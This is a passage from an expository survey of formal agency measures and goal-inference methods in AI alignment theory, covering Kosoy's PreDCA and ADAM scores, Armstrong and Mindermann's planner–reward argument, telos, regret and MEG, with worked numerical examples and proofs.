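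Kosoy considered this the most serious objection to the framework, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Perhaps people don't think as physicalists, or perhaps something is wrong with the mathematics. When a reader asked how the framework could model humans, she said she didn't know.

### Inferring a goal from a score

Kosoy's 2022 proposal, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), requires an AI system to model human beings. The system would first look for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It would then decide which of them is its user, infer the utility function that the user had before the system started, and pursue it.

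To infer the goal of a program G, PreDCA gives each candidate utility function a weight:

weight(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr [ U(⌜G⌝, π) ≥ U(⌜G⌝, G*) ], for a policy π drawn from ξ.

A candidate utility function U gains weight if random policies rarely do as well on it as G does, and loses weight if it takes long to describe. The base-two logarithm of the weight is g(G) − K(U), where g(G) is the score computed with U. This difference also measures how agent-like the program is. Infinitely many programs would produce a user's behaviour so far, and PreDCA chooses the one with the largest difference. It also uses g alone to recognize the user, by excluding agents whose scores are far above the human range.

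Suppose a program loads 20 parcels, each addressed north or south, into a northbound or a southbound lorry. It puts 18 in the right lorry. The other two, which are the only fragile parcels, are addressed south but go north. The baseline tosses a fair coin for each parcel, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely policies.

The first candidate goal is to send every parcel to its address. There are 211 ways of loading the lorries that get at least 18 parcels right (190 with two mistakes, 20 with one and 1 with none). The second goal is to send fragile parcels north and the rest to their addresses. Only the program's own choices do this perfectly. Suppose the first goal takes 8 bits to describe and the second takes 13.

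| Candidate goal | Policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every parcel to its address | 211 | 12.28 | 8 | 4.28 |
| Fragile parcels north, others to their address | 1 | 20 | 13 | 7 |

The second goal gets 6.6 times the weight of the first, so if these are the only candidates, it has a probability of 87 per cent. But if the second goal took 16 bits to describe instead of 13, the first would be slightly more probable, and a change of universal machine could easily add those 3 bits.

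The formula can be read as an ordinary comparison of likelihoods, although dividing by a tail probability may look like the p-value mistake. Suppose agents are quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of the baseline. A quantilizer that aims to send every parcel to its address, and chooses among the policies that get at least 18 right, makes this program's exact choices one time in 211. A quantilizer that aims to send fragile parcels north, and does so perfectly, makes them every time. Multiplying these likelihoods by 2^(−8) and 2^(−13) gives the same ratio of 6.6. The formula therefore assumes that an agent's mistakes are random for its level of success, and it sets that level to fit the agent's behaviour as well as possible.

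### "Behave exactly like this brain"

A reader of the proposal asked what happens if the baseline gives every sequence of actions equal probability. If the number of choices a person makes is greater than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, the winning goal seems to be "behave exactly as this brain would".

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person's policy takes 1 million bits to describe and their real goal takes 1,000. They repeatedly choose between two actions, and 90 per cent of their choices serve the goal. After 1 million choices, the goal of copying the brain exactly has a g of 1 million bits, and subtracting the length of that goal leaves about zero. Under a uniform baseline, a random policy has about a 2^(−531,000) chance of serving the real goal at least as well as the person does, so the real goal is ahead with about 530,000 bits after its length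 is subtracted. But each further choice adds a full bit to the copying goal and, because of the person's mistakes, an average of only about 0.53 bits to the real goal. After 3 million choices, the copying goal has 2 million bits left and the real goal has about 1.59 million.

With a simplicity prior as the baseline, the person's own policy has a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000,000), however many choices they make. For the copying goal, g therefore can't be much above 1 million bits, and g − K(U) stays near zero, as the 2020 score did for a reward for copying a policy. If the policies that serve the real goal equally well have a combined probability of 2^(−600,000), the real goal scores 600,000 − 1,000 = 599,000 bits.

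That last figure assumes that no short program does as well as the person. If running time is not penalized and the world prior is computable, a search for the best policy may take only a few thousand bits to describe, which would nearly eliminate the real goal's advantage. The baseline therefore has to penalize computation too, as the cost C did in 2020. Kosoy likewise treats g as a function of the cost of computational resources.

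Another reader worried about goals that people would endorse only after more thought. Suppose one candidate goal defines happiness as a certain chemical state of the brain, and another defines it as a wiser person would but takes 50 more bits to describe. Ordinary human behaviour may serve both goals about equally well, in which case the chemical definition gets 2^50 times the weight, even though a system that pursued it might drug everyone.

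### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives a general argument against inferring goals in this way. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all their skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy if p(R) is that policy.

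Knowing the whole policy does not narrow down the reward function R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. An AI system that knew only the policy could therefore be maximizing the wrong reward function. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The natural remedy is to prefer simple pairs, but three of the simplest are useless:

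- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward for doing what the policy does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty for doing what the policy does

A short program can build each of these from any compatible pair by computing the pair's policy and repackaging it as a new pair. In any reasonable programming language, each is therefore at most a few bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

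The same goes for reversing the person's goal. If we negate the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it is given, the behaviour doesn't change and the description grows by only a few bits. The commuter who follows the forecast may be competently avoiding the rain or trying to get soaked and failing as badly as anyone could. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* concludes that having preferences is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about an agent. It feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way.

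Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than these, and they give three arguments. First, a reasonable pair must specify how strong every bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments, so choosing one view takes extra information. Third, nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour, after centuries of trying.

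The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the conjecture could be false even if all three arguments are sound. The reasonable pair might be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour, since people may behave as they do because they have certain goals and biases. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the reasonable one. He added that the same reasoning would undermine physics. We can replace any set of laws and initial conditions with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, yet most people think simplicity can still lead us to the real laws.

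Armstrong answered that a reasonable pair of planner and reward determines a complicated pattern of biases as well as the policy, whereas the biases in the useless pairs are trivial. A reasonable pair must therefore take a longer program to describe, unless the biases are easy to compute from the policy, and nobody has found a way to do that. Kokotajlo thought this argument was circular, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the biases, they add no length. He didn't claim that it does contain them, and he suspected for other reasons that simplicity was not enough to pick out a reasonable pair. One reason was that the best theory of the brain may not divide it into a planner and a reward.

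His reply does less to solve the problem of the reversed goal. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its mirror image may be only 5 bits longer. A simplicity prior then gives the mirror image odds of 1 to 32, or about 3 per cent, which is a large risk of pursuing the opposite of what someone wants. The choice of machine can shift those odds in either direction.

PreDCA's formula handles this case because it doesn't let the planner vary freely. Against four equally likely policies, following the forecast scores 2 bits if the commuter wants to stay dry, but 0 if the commuter wants to get wet, because every policy does at least as well. A reward of zero also scores 0, and the reward for copying the policy gains nothing under a simplicity baseline. The formula excludes these explanations by assuming that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such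 assumptions *normative* because observation can't establish them, and they hoped that a few simple ones would be enough. Their theorem and Kosoy's formula are therefore compatible.

It is unclear whether this assumption suits humans, whose mistakes are systematic. For example, the parcel program's two errors might come from a scanner that misreads fragile labels, in which case the program's goal is still to send every parcel to its address. But the formula gives more weight to the goal of sending fragile parcels north, and if the fault persists, each further mistake of this kind strengthens the wrong conclusion.

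Kosoy acknowledged that the utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous when an agent is imperfect. She suspected that an AI system could choose among the candidate functions arbitrarily or cautiously. There is a natural score that depends on the utility function, and she took this as a sign that the function can be inferred. No one has proved that the formula recovers an imperfect agent's goal, though in 2023 she stated a new conjecture about when a high score determines the goal.

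## 2023 onwards: Kosoy's agency measure and its variants

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy returned to the question of how to tell which systems are agents, and what they want, without assuming a utility function in advance. She hoped to use the answer to infer people's values from their behaviour and to study how agents arise without a designer, as in evolution. Her revised score is the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure*, or ADAM. She called the definition tentative and listed two variants, one of which has the form of Yudkowsky's score.

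### The three formulas

The main version is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ with expected utility at least as high as that of π. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because the scores may approach a limit without reaching it.)

The first term is the complexity of the simplest rival, as in the unbounded definition of 2020. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) had already used a similar quantity, the lowest complexity of any best policy, to measure how difficult a task is. One of its examples shows why we should measure the complexity of the policy and not of the actions. In this example, an environment produces random bits and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The sequence of actions is as complex as the random bits, but the policy "repeat the last bit" is very short.

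The measure represents an agent's beliefs in a new way, through a universal Turing machine M. M defines the simplicity prior ζ_M, in which an environment is probable if a short program produces it on M. We can choose the agent's beliefs by choosing M, because we can design a machine on which any environment we like has a short program. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program, on a fixed reference machine, that describes both the utility function U and the machine M. If U and M both involve the rules of chess, the rules count only once.

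Counting the length of M closes the loophole in the 2020 definition, which let an arbitrary table of responses earn a high score from an environment that punished any departure from it. That environment is probable under ζ_M only if M contains the relevant part of the table. If a rival has to copy 690 coin-flip actions, M also needs about 690 bits to describe them, so the score from this explanation is about zero.

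The same rule removes credit for facts that an agent happens to know. In the earlier lock example, entering the right ten-bit code scored 10 bits because the score deducted nothing for the judge's knowledge of the code. Suppose a burglar enters a random 1,000-digit binary code correctly on his first attempt. If M doesn't contain the code, his policy looks no better than entering any other code. If M does contain it, describing M takes about as many bits as describing the rival policies.

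Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant. The prior ζ_M depends only on M, so the expected utilities stay the same, and by the invariance theorem each of the two complexities changes by at most a constant.

The second formula replaces the simplest rival with the total probability of all the rivals:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ −log₂ Pr(π′ does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ], for π′ drawn from ξ.

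The first term is Yudkowsky's score with policies in place of outcomes. The subtracted term resembles his 2008 reply to Hanson about counting the length of a goal's description. Yudkowsky made the two points separately, and g′ combines them in one formula.

The third formula takes an average over explanations instead of choosing the best one:

g″(π) = log₂ of the average of 1 / Pr(π′ does at least as well as π), for U and M drawn from a simplicity prior ψ.

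Each pair's weight is its prior probability divided by the probability of its rivals, which is how PreDCA weights candidate goals. So g″ is the logarithm of the total weight, and g′ is the logarithm of the largest weight. In the parcel example, the two candidate goals had weights of 2^4.28 and 2^7. If they were the only candidates, g′ would be 7 bits and g″ would be 7.20 bits.

### Proofs of the inequalities

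As in 2020, the policies π is compared with include π itself, so g(π) is at most K(π). Kosoy therefore interprets g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

We can compare g with g′ by fixing U and M. The rivals' total probability includes the simplest rival's probability, so the negative logarithm of the total is at most the simplest rival's complexity, up to a constant. This holds for every U and M, so g is at least g′, up to a constant.

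g″ is also at least g′, up to a constant, because a weighted average of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them multiplied by its weight. The prior ψ gives each pair (U, M) a weight of about 2^(−K(U, M)), and the logarithm of that pair's contribution to the average is the expression in brackets in the formula for g′.

Kosoy left open whether all three are equal up to a constant. To see how they could differ, suppose a goal and machine take 5 bits to describe, and a policy has 1,024 rivals of complexity 20 and none simpler. The simplest rival contributes 20 bits to g. Together the rivals have probability 1,024 × 2^(−20) = 2^(−10), so they contribute only 10 bits to g′. If eight different goal-machine pairs explain the policy equally well, g″ also rises by 3 bits.

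| Score | One 5-bit explanation | Eight 5-bit explanations |
|---|---|---|
| g | 15 | 15 |
| g′ | 5 | 5 |
| g″ | about 5 | about 8 |

### Sets that have simple members

The example assigned complexities freely, but real Kolmogorov complexities constrain one another. If a short program could list the 1,024 rivals, another short program could pick out the first one, which would then be simpler than assumed. Epstein and Levin (2011) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Sets Have Simple Members*. It concerns the *halting sequence*, an infinite list of which programs halt, which no program can compute. A set's information about this list is the number of bits by which access to the list would shorten the set's description.

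The theorem says that the complexity of the simplest string in a finite set is at most minus the logarithm of the set's total probability, plus the information the set contains about the halting sequence, plus terms that grow only logarithmically. For example, the earlier set of 1,000-bit strings with no program shorter than 990 bits has a total probability of roughly 2^(−50) or more. To pick out its members, we have to know what all the shorter programs print and which of them never halt. By the theorem, the set must contain roughly 900 bits of information about the halting sequence.

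Epstein and Levin call such sets "exotic". Levin claims in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (2014) that no natural or artificial process can generate one. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) states the result in terms of *stochastic* sets, which are typical of some simple probability distribution. The two quantities can differ greatly for arbitrary sets, but not for stochastic ones.

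The logarithmic terms matter for small numbers. The bound in *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) adds twice the complexity of minus the logarithm of the total probability, written as a whole number. When that number is 10 bits, the added term could easily exceed the 10-bit gap in our example, so the theorem doesn't exclude that gap. When the number is 1,000 bits, the added term is only a few dozen bits.

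We can apply the theorem to policies when a problem has a fixed number of steps, the utilities and probabilities are exact fractions, and a program can compute the world prior. Each policy is then a finite table, and a program given U, the prior and π can list all the rivals. Apart from a few bits for the program itself, a computation can't add information about the halting sequence to what its inputs contain. So if U, the prior and π contain little of this information, the set of rivals also contains little. The complexity of the simplest rival and the total probability then agree closely, and so do g and g′ for that explanation.

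ADAM itself is harder because no program can compute ζ_M. Deciding which policies do at least as well as π may require knowing which programs halt, so the set of rivals may be exotic even if π is ordinary. The set is also infinite, while the theorem covers only finite sets. The theorem therefore makes a large gap unlikely in a simplified version of the problem, but doesn't settle Kosoy's question.

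### How high the scores go

AIXI has an infinite score when no computable policy can match it, which depends on the goal. If the goal is so easy that a simple policy is optimal, that policy matches AIXI, so AIXI's score is low.

Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores too. To construct such policies, we choose U and M so that no computable policy is optimal. Among the finitely many policies of complexity at most n, we take the one with the highest expected utility, or the simplest if several tie. No simpler policy does as well, so the chosen policy's score is at least its complexity minus K(U, M). As n grows, the chosen policies become better and more complex while K(U, M) stays the same, so nearly all the bits in their descriptions count towards g.

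Kosoy knows that g′ also grows without limit for such policies, but not whether it grows as fast as their complexity, so she slightly prefers g. The Epstein–Levin theorem is also least useful for these policies, because we had to compare uncomputable expected utilities to find them.

The scores have no upper limit, but they may still be widely spaced. Kosoy asked for a function f, growing as slowly as possible, such that for every n some policy has a score between n and f(n).

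She also asked how agentic a *finite-state machine* can be. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and a table gives its next state and action for each state and observation. With 1,024 states, two observations and two actions, the table has 2,048 entries. Each entry takes 10 bits for the next state and 1 for the action, so the whole table takes 22,528 bits. The table's length for n states is proportional to n log n, and this length is an upper limit on g. Kosoy asked whether there are ever-larger machines whose scores grow at least in proportion to n.

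A reader suggested that the scores must be far lower, because a short program could do as well as any machine with up to 1,024 states by trying them all and imitating the best. Kosoy replied that no program can compare the machines, because their expected utilities depend on the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable. The program could approximate the utilities using some digits of *Chaitin's constant*, the probability that a random program halts. But it couldn't compute those digits either, so it would have to contain them, which would make it longer.

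### Policies chosen at random

Kosoy restated her 2020 conjecture that chance is unlikely to produce agency. If a program ϖ turns coin flips into deterministic policies, the average g of those policies should be at most K(ϖ), up to a constant.

A short proof works for g′ if the prior ξ includes policies produced from coin flips in this way. The program ϖ then makes up at least about 2^(−K(ϖ)) of ξ, so any set of policies is at most 2^K(ϖ) times as probable under ϖ as under ξ, ignoring a constant factor.

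For a fixed U and M, a policy drawn from ξ has a tail probability of 2^(−t) or less with probability at most 2^(−t). For a policy produced by ϖ, the bound is 2^(K(ϖ) − t). Because g′ subtracts the length of the explanation, this pair gives a g′ of at least s bits only if t is at least s + K(U, M). Summing over all pairs gives a probability of at most 2^(K(ϖ) − s), because the terms 2^(−K(U, M)) sum to no more than 1. Each extra bit above K(ϖ) therefore halves the bound, so the average g′ can exceed K(ϖ) by only a constant.

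The proof doesn't work for g, because the simplest rival may be much more complex than the rivals' total probability suggests. But if g and g′ turn out to be equal up to a constant, Kosoy's conjecture follows.

### Whether a high score determines the goal

To study how well ADAM identifies an agent's goal, Kosoy fixed the world prior and left only the utility function to be inferred. The natural candidates are the utility functions that give the highest or nearly the highest score. As before, this excludes a reward for copying the policy if the policy has a high score. She didn't expect a definite answer for every system. A rock, for example, has no natural utility function, and the best candidate may depend on the choice of universal machine.

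She did expect an answer for policies with very high scores, and she stated a conjecture about the extreme case. Suppose a policy is optimal under the Solomonoff prior for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. The conjecture was that they must be *locally equivalent*. This means that any infinite history has some finite beginning such that, for all histories that start the same way,

U₁ = αU₂ + β, with α greater than 0.

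The numbers α and β can differ from one beginning to another. Kosoy allowed this because a limited number of small changes in reward may not affect which policy is best.

The conjecture is false as stated. A reader asked whether we could change the utility function in places that the optimal policy never reaches. In Go, for example, giving a strange losing position a utility of −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change how to win. Kosoy agreed and gave a counterexample. Suppose the optimal policy for U₁ never opens a certain door. Let U₂ be the same as U₁, except that U₂ is zero for every history in which the agent opens the door. With utilities between 0 and 1, opening the door is no better under U₂ than under U₁, so the policy is also optimal for U₂. But after the door opens, U₂ is constant while U₁ may vary, so the two aren't locally equivalent.

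This matters for Kosoy's plan to have an AI system pursue a person's goals. A system with more options than the person might be able to open the door safely, and the person's behaviour wouldn't show what they would want on the other side. A simplicity prior helps a little because the exception for the door makes U₂ longer, though perhaps by only a few dozen bits.

Another reader found a counterexample that doesn't rely on places the policy avoids. In an adapted version, an agent wants to keep a streak going, and one action always gives the best chance of continuing it. If the streak lasts n steps, U₁ is 1 − 2^(−n) and U₂ is 1 − 3^(−n). Always choosing that action is optimal for both. But near the history in which the streak never ends, no α and β turn one function into the other, because 3^(−n) shrinks faster than 2^(−n).

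The optimal policy in this example is very simple, so its score is low. The reader suspected that the problem would remain for policies with infinite scores but found it hard to construct an example. Kosoy still thinks some version of the conjecture may be true.

### Strong optimizers with short programs

Another reader argued that ADAM gives low scores to some of the strongest optimizers. Suppose a general planning program takes 1,000 bits and approximates AIXI, with a number n that determines how good the approximation is. We give it a goal that takes 5,000 bits to describe. We can make n enormous without adding much to the program by using the *Ackermann function* A, which grows extremely fast. A(4, 4) is far too long to write out in full, but its description takes only a few bits. The complete agent therefore takes about 6,000 bits.

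Its score should be at most about 2,000. If the explanation with the highest score uses a utility function of at least 4,000 bits, the score is at most 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000, because the agent is one of its own rivals. If the utility function is shorter, say 300 bits, we can give it to the same planning program, which produces an agent of about 1,300 bits. This new agent is a rival if it does at least as well on that utility function as the original agent, which was designed for something else. The score is then at most 1,300 − 300 = 1,000.

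In general, if n is A(k, k), the limit is twice the length of the planning program plus about log k bits. The reader acknowledged that the comparison between the two agents is an assumption and may fail for some goals. An exception would probably have to involve programs that halt only after more than A(k, k) steps. If the assumption holds in nearly every case, a very high score requires information that even an enormous computation can't supply, which is an odd requirement for a measure of agency.

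Kosoy replied that she was aware of the problem and expected the unbounded measure to be only a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a measure of complexity that includes the computation required. She gave the cost C from 2020 as an example, though she would prefer a measure based on a simplicity prior that accounts for limited computing power.

We can test this reply on a program that finds good plans by brute force. Suppose its code takes 500 bits, it examines 2^300 plans before each move, and its goal and prior take 80 bits. Under K, this explanation gives it a score of at most 420. Under C, with a weight of 1 on the logarithm of running time, the search adds 300 bits, so the score is 720 if no policy with a lower C does as well. Doubling the number of plans adds one bit if the longer search improves the program's decisions and no policy with a lower C can match them.

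The same change affects the search through all machines with 1,024 states. There are about 2^22,528 possible tables, so trying them all adds about 22,528 bits to the total, as much as storing the best table would. This would be true even if a program could compute the world prior and make the comparisons.

A long search doesn't guarantee a high score, however, because ADAM measures how hard it is to match a policy rather than how much computation a particular program uses. In the game of Nim, players take objects from piles, and a short rule of binary arithmetic identifies the winning moves. A program might examine 2^300 lines of play and then choose the same moves as the rule. Both programs implement the same policy, so they have the same score, and the rule takes little computation, which limits how high that score can be.

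Kosoy's reply answers the objection in principle but makes the score even harder to establish. To show that a chess program has a high score, we would have to prove that no short, fast program plays as well. Nobody knows how to prove such limits for most problems of practical interest. Finding a short, fast rival lowers our estimate for a given goal, while finding a better explanation can raise it, so if we stop the calculation early, the true score could be higher or lower than our estimate.

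Counting running time also makes g and g′ harder to compare. Epstein and Levin note that results like theirs usually extend to complexity measures with limited memory, but often not to those with limited time. The difficulty comes from *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### Short goals that don't describe what a system wants

Another objection applies to any test of agency that looks for a simple utility function. A critic gave the example of a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. One could probably write an energy function such that minimizing it amounts to running the network. This function has the form of a utility function, but it refers to the network's internal numbers, so we would learn little from it about what the characters in the model's text are trying to achieve.

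ADAM excludes the simplest version of this example. The critic expected the energy function to be about as complex as the network. If so, subtracting the function's length leaves little or nothing. ADAM's utility functions also assign values to histories of actions and observations, so we would first have to restate the energy function in those terms.

The critic expected that shorter, approximate energy functions would also exist. Whether one of these produces a high score depends on how we measure complexity. With K, the score is low if a short program can find the minimum energy. With C, finding the minimum may take a lot of computation, so the score may be high.

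A molecule that reliably settles into its lowest-energy shape may have a short energy function, even if calculating the shape takes an enormous amount of computation. If we treat each starting condition as an observation and each shape as an action, the molecule could score many bits, although few people would say that it wants anything. Including computation therefore helps ADAM identify strong optimizers, but may also make it count more physical processes as agents.

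Another limitation is that ADAM's utility functions depend only on what the agent does and observes, which Kosoy describes as a problem with AIXI in general. People also care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. We can replace the number of cases with an estimate based on observations, but that estimate depends on the agent's beliefs. If we are wrong about those beliefs, we can also be wrong about what the agent values.

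### Related measures

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* reaches a formula close to g′ by different reasoning. It defines an agent's *telos* as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of a goal that the behaviour maximizes. A utility function that always returns 0 is very short, but every behaviour maximizes it. The post therefore adds to the goal's complexity the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour among all those that maximize the goal.

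Suppose a policy takes 500 bits to describe, its goal takes 60, and all the policies that maximize this goal have a combined probability of 2^(−450). Picking out this policy from among them takes 50 bits, so the telos is 500 − 60 − 50 = 390 bits, up to a constant. With the world prior fixed, g′ gives the same answer, 450 − 60 = 390, because the policy's own complexity cancels out. Unlike g′, telos only considers goals that the policy maximizes perfectly, so it excludes goals that the agent pursues with occasional mistakes. The post gives a paperclip-making AI as an example of high telos and a pocket calculator as an example of low telos, with humans in between.

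Published work on ADAM itself appears scarce. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) restates the formula and compares it with a measure designed for experiments. It mistakenly describes g as roughly the complexity of the simplest utility function that explains a policy, when g subtracts that complexity. It also says that random policies have scores near zero, which Kosoy has only conjectured.

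The paper's own measure is the probability that a given policy is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function, divided by the probability of drawing that policy uniformly at random. This avoids a search over every utility function and universal machine. A second version uses sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, as a substitute for simple ones.

This can rank policies very differently from a policy score. Suppose each of the commuter's three outcomes has an independent random reward between −1 and 1. Following the forecast and defying it are then each optimal 10 per cent of the time, while always taking the bus and always walking are each optimal 40 per cent of the time. Drawing one of the four policies uniformly gives each a probability of 25 per cent, so following the forecast scores 0.4 and always taking the bus scores 1.6. Following the forecast was the best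 policy for the commuter's actual goal, but it scores lower here because fewer goals make the forecast worth using.

To estimate such ratios in larger problems, the paper trains classifiers to tell how a policy was generated. In tests on a simulated taxi, the classifiers learned to separate the training examples but gave inconclusive results on new policies. One test took trained policies and randomly changed some of the actions that kept the taxi in the same state. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than policies trained to deliver passengers.

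## Regret and predictability as alternatives to rank

A policy score measures how rarely chance would produce a policy as good as the one we are judging. Regret measures how much utility the policy loses. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced in 2024, measures how well we can predict the policy's choices from a goal. In the problems below, once we fix the goal and the world prior, all three depend on the policy's expected utility, but in different ways.

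### From regret to bits

Fix a utility function, a world prior and a baseline. Every policy's regret is then measured from the same best policy, so a random policy π′ does at least as well as π exactly when its regret is no greater. The policy score is therefore

score(π) = −log₂ Pr [ regret(π′) ≤ regret(π) ], for a policy π′ drawn from the baseline.

This identity follows directly from the definitions. It doesn't come from Kosoy's posts, and neither do the examples below.

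On a given task, lower regret never lowers the score, because any policy that does at least as well as the better of two policies also does at least as well as the worse one. Across tasks, policies with the same score can have very different regrets, and a policy with lower regret can have a lower score. Suppose the baseline picks one of 1,024 policies with equal chances. The best is worth 1, the second best 0.99 and the rest 0. The second-best policy has a regret of only 0.01, and it scores 9 bits because two policies in 1,024 do at least as well. If it were worth 0.01, its regret would be 0.99, but it would still score 9 bits. On another task where half of all policies are optimal, an optimal policy has zero regret but scores only 1 bit.

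To convert regret into bits, we need to know how much regret random policies have on that task. For the commuter's four policies, regrets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 convert to 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits.

*Bayesian regret* compares a policy with the best informed policy in each environment and averages the shortfall over the world prior. The identity holds here too, because the informed policies' average is again the same for every policy we judge. When the commuter gives even odds to the good forecaster and the guesser, following the forecast has a Bayesian regret of 0.25, as calculated earlier, and still scores 2 bits.

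The amount of Bayesian regret contains information that the score doesn't. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that it depends on how we divide uncertainty between not knowing which environment we are in and chance within each environment. Suppose the commuter replaces her two possible forecasters with a single one who is right 65 per cent of the time. On a single morning, every policy keeps the same expected utility, and following the forecast still scores 2 bits. But the Bayesian regret of following it falls from 0.25 to 0, because she no longer believes there is anything to learn about the forecaster.

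The identity doesn't hold for the largest regret a policy could have in any one environment. Suppose the commuter thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the forecaster is a guesser. Taking the bus is then worth 6 and following the forecast 5.65, so the bus scores 2 bits and following the forecast scores 1. But taking the bus has a regret of 1 if the forecaster is good, while following the forecast never has a regret above 0.5. Someone who wanted to limit their largest possible regret would therefore follow the forecast, despite its lower score.

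To find a policy's regret, we have to know how well the best policy does, but we can estimate its rank without this by drawing random policies and counting how many do at least as well. Sampling works only for low scores. With a thousand draws we can recognize a score of 5 bits, but confirming one of 30 bits would take billions.

### Learning guarantees and traps

Learning theorists use regret mainly to prove guarantees. A *regret bound* is a limit on regret that holds in every environment of some class. Suppose an agent's total regret after T steps never exceeds the square root of T. After 10,000 steps it has lost at most 100 units, or 0.01 per step, and after a million steps at most 0.001 per step. Its average performance approaches that of a policy designed with knowledge of the environment.

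Kosoy considers such guarantees essential to a theory of learning. In her terms, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a regret bound shows what an agent can learn and how quickly. Maximizing expected utility under a prior ensures good performance only on average over many possible worlds, so the agent may still perform badly in the actual one.

No regret bound can cover all computable environments, because some contain *traps*, or irreversible mistakes. In Kosoy's example, action A leads to permanent failure in one environment and permanent success in another, while action B does the reverse. The agent finds out which environment it is in too late to use the knowledge. This applies even to AIXI. Other agents can create traps too, since they may remember a betrayal and never forgive it.

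A policy score is still defined when there are traps. Suppose success pays 1 at every step and failure pays 0, and the baseline chooses A or B with equal chances. If the world prior assigns 90 per cent probability to the environment where B succeeds, choosing B scores 1 bit. This doesn't show that rank has solved the problem, because the regret of B relative to the best policy under the same prior is also defined, and it is zero. Both numbers are defined because the prior averages over the two environments, and neither helps an agent that chooses B in the environment where B fails.

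For a fair comparison with a regret bound, we should require a minimum score in every environment. Always choosing A scores 1 bit in one environment and 0 in the other, and so does always choosing B. Tossing a coin scores 1 bit in both, the highest score possible, because it is worth half a unit per step in each environment and only one of the two fixed policies is worth at least that much there.

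A guarantee about rank is therefore possible where a regret bound is not, but it is a poor one. The agent that tosses a coin has a one-half chance of failing forever, so its expected regret grows by half a unit at every step. Its score doesn't show that it has learned anything. If we consider only policies that never randomize, as Kosoy's 2023 definition does, no policy scores above zero in both environments. Rank also doesn't measure how well an agent will do in whichever environment it faces, which is what regret bounds were meant to measure.

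One of Kosoy's proposed solutions still uses regret but measures it against a different policy. The agent starts with some actions it knows are safe. Trying them may reveal other safe actions, and trying those may reveal more. We then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only the safe actions it could have discovered this way, so it doesn't have to match a policy that knew from the start which of two unmarked doors to open.

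Even without traps, Kosoy's password game rules out a regret bound that depends only on the length of the environment's description and the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. The game's description stays short while the search for the password becomes very long. She suggests treating arbitrary information like the password as chance, and hopes for a regret bound that counts it separately from the structured information in the environment's description.

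### How far Kosoy's scores are regret-based

With the utility function and prior fixed, we can describe Kosoy's scores in terms of regret. The first term of ADAM is the complexity of the simplest policy whose regret is no greater than that of π. Her tail-probability variants add up the probabilities of all such policies. The scores are "regret-based" only in this limited sense, because they depend on the order of the regrets and not on their size.

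The label fits less well when the goal must also be inferred. A policy has no regret if every outcome has the same utility, or if the reward is for copying that policy. If each policy were judged by the goal that gives it the least regret, every policy would therefore get a perfect score. Kosoy's scores avoid this because they measure how hard a policy is to match and then subtract the length of the goal's description, so "rank-based" describes them better. Kosoy treats regret bounds and ADAM as parts of two separate problems, one about what a learning agent can achieve and the other about recognizing agents that already exist.

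### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MEG also starts from the problem of recognizing agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MEG therefore measures how much better we can predict a policy's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

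To turn a goal into predictions, we need to know how competent the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that an agent could reach. For each level they take the policy that reaches it while acting as randomly as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and its success. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

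e^(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. If β is large, the agent almost always chooses the best action, and if β is large and negative, it almost always chooses the worst. Writing π_β for this policy, the measure is

MEG(π) = max over β of the expected sum, over all decisions π makes, of [ log₂ π_β(action chosen) − log₂(1 / number of actions) ].

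The second term is the baseline, a prediction that gives every action equal probability. Subtracting it gives a goal a positive score only if the goal predicts actions better than the baseline.

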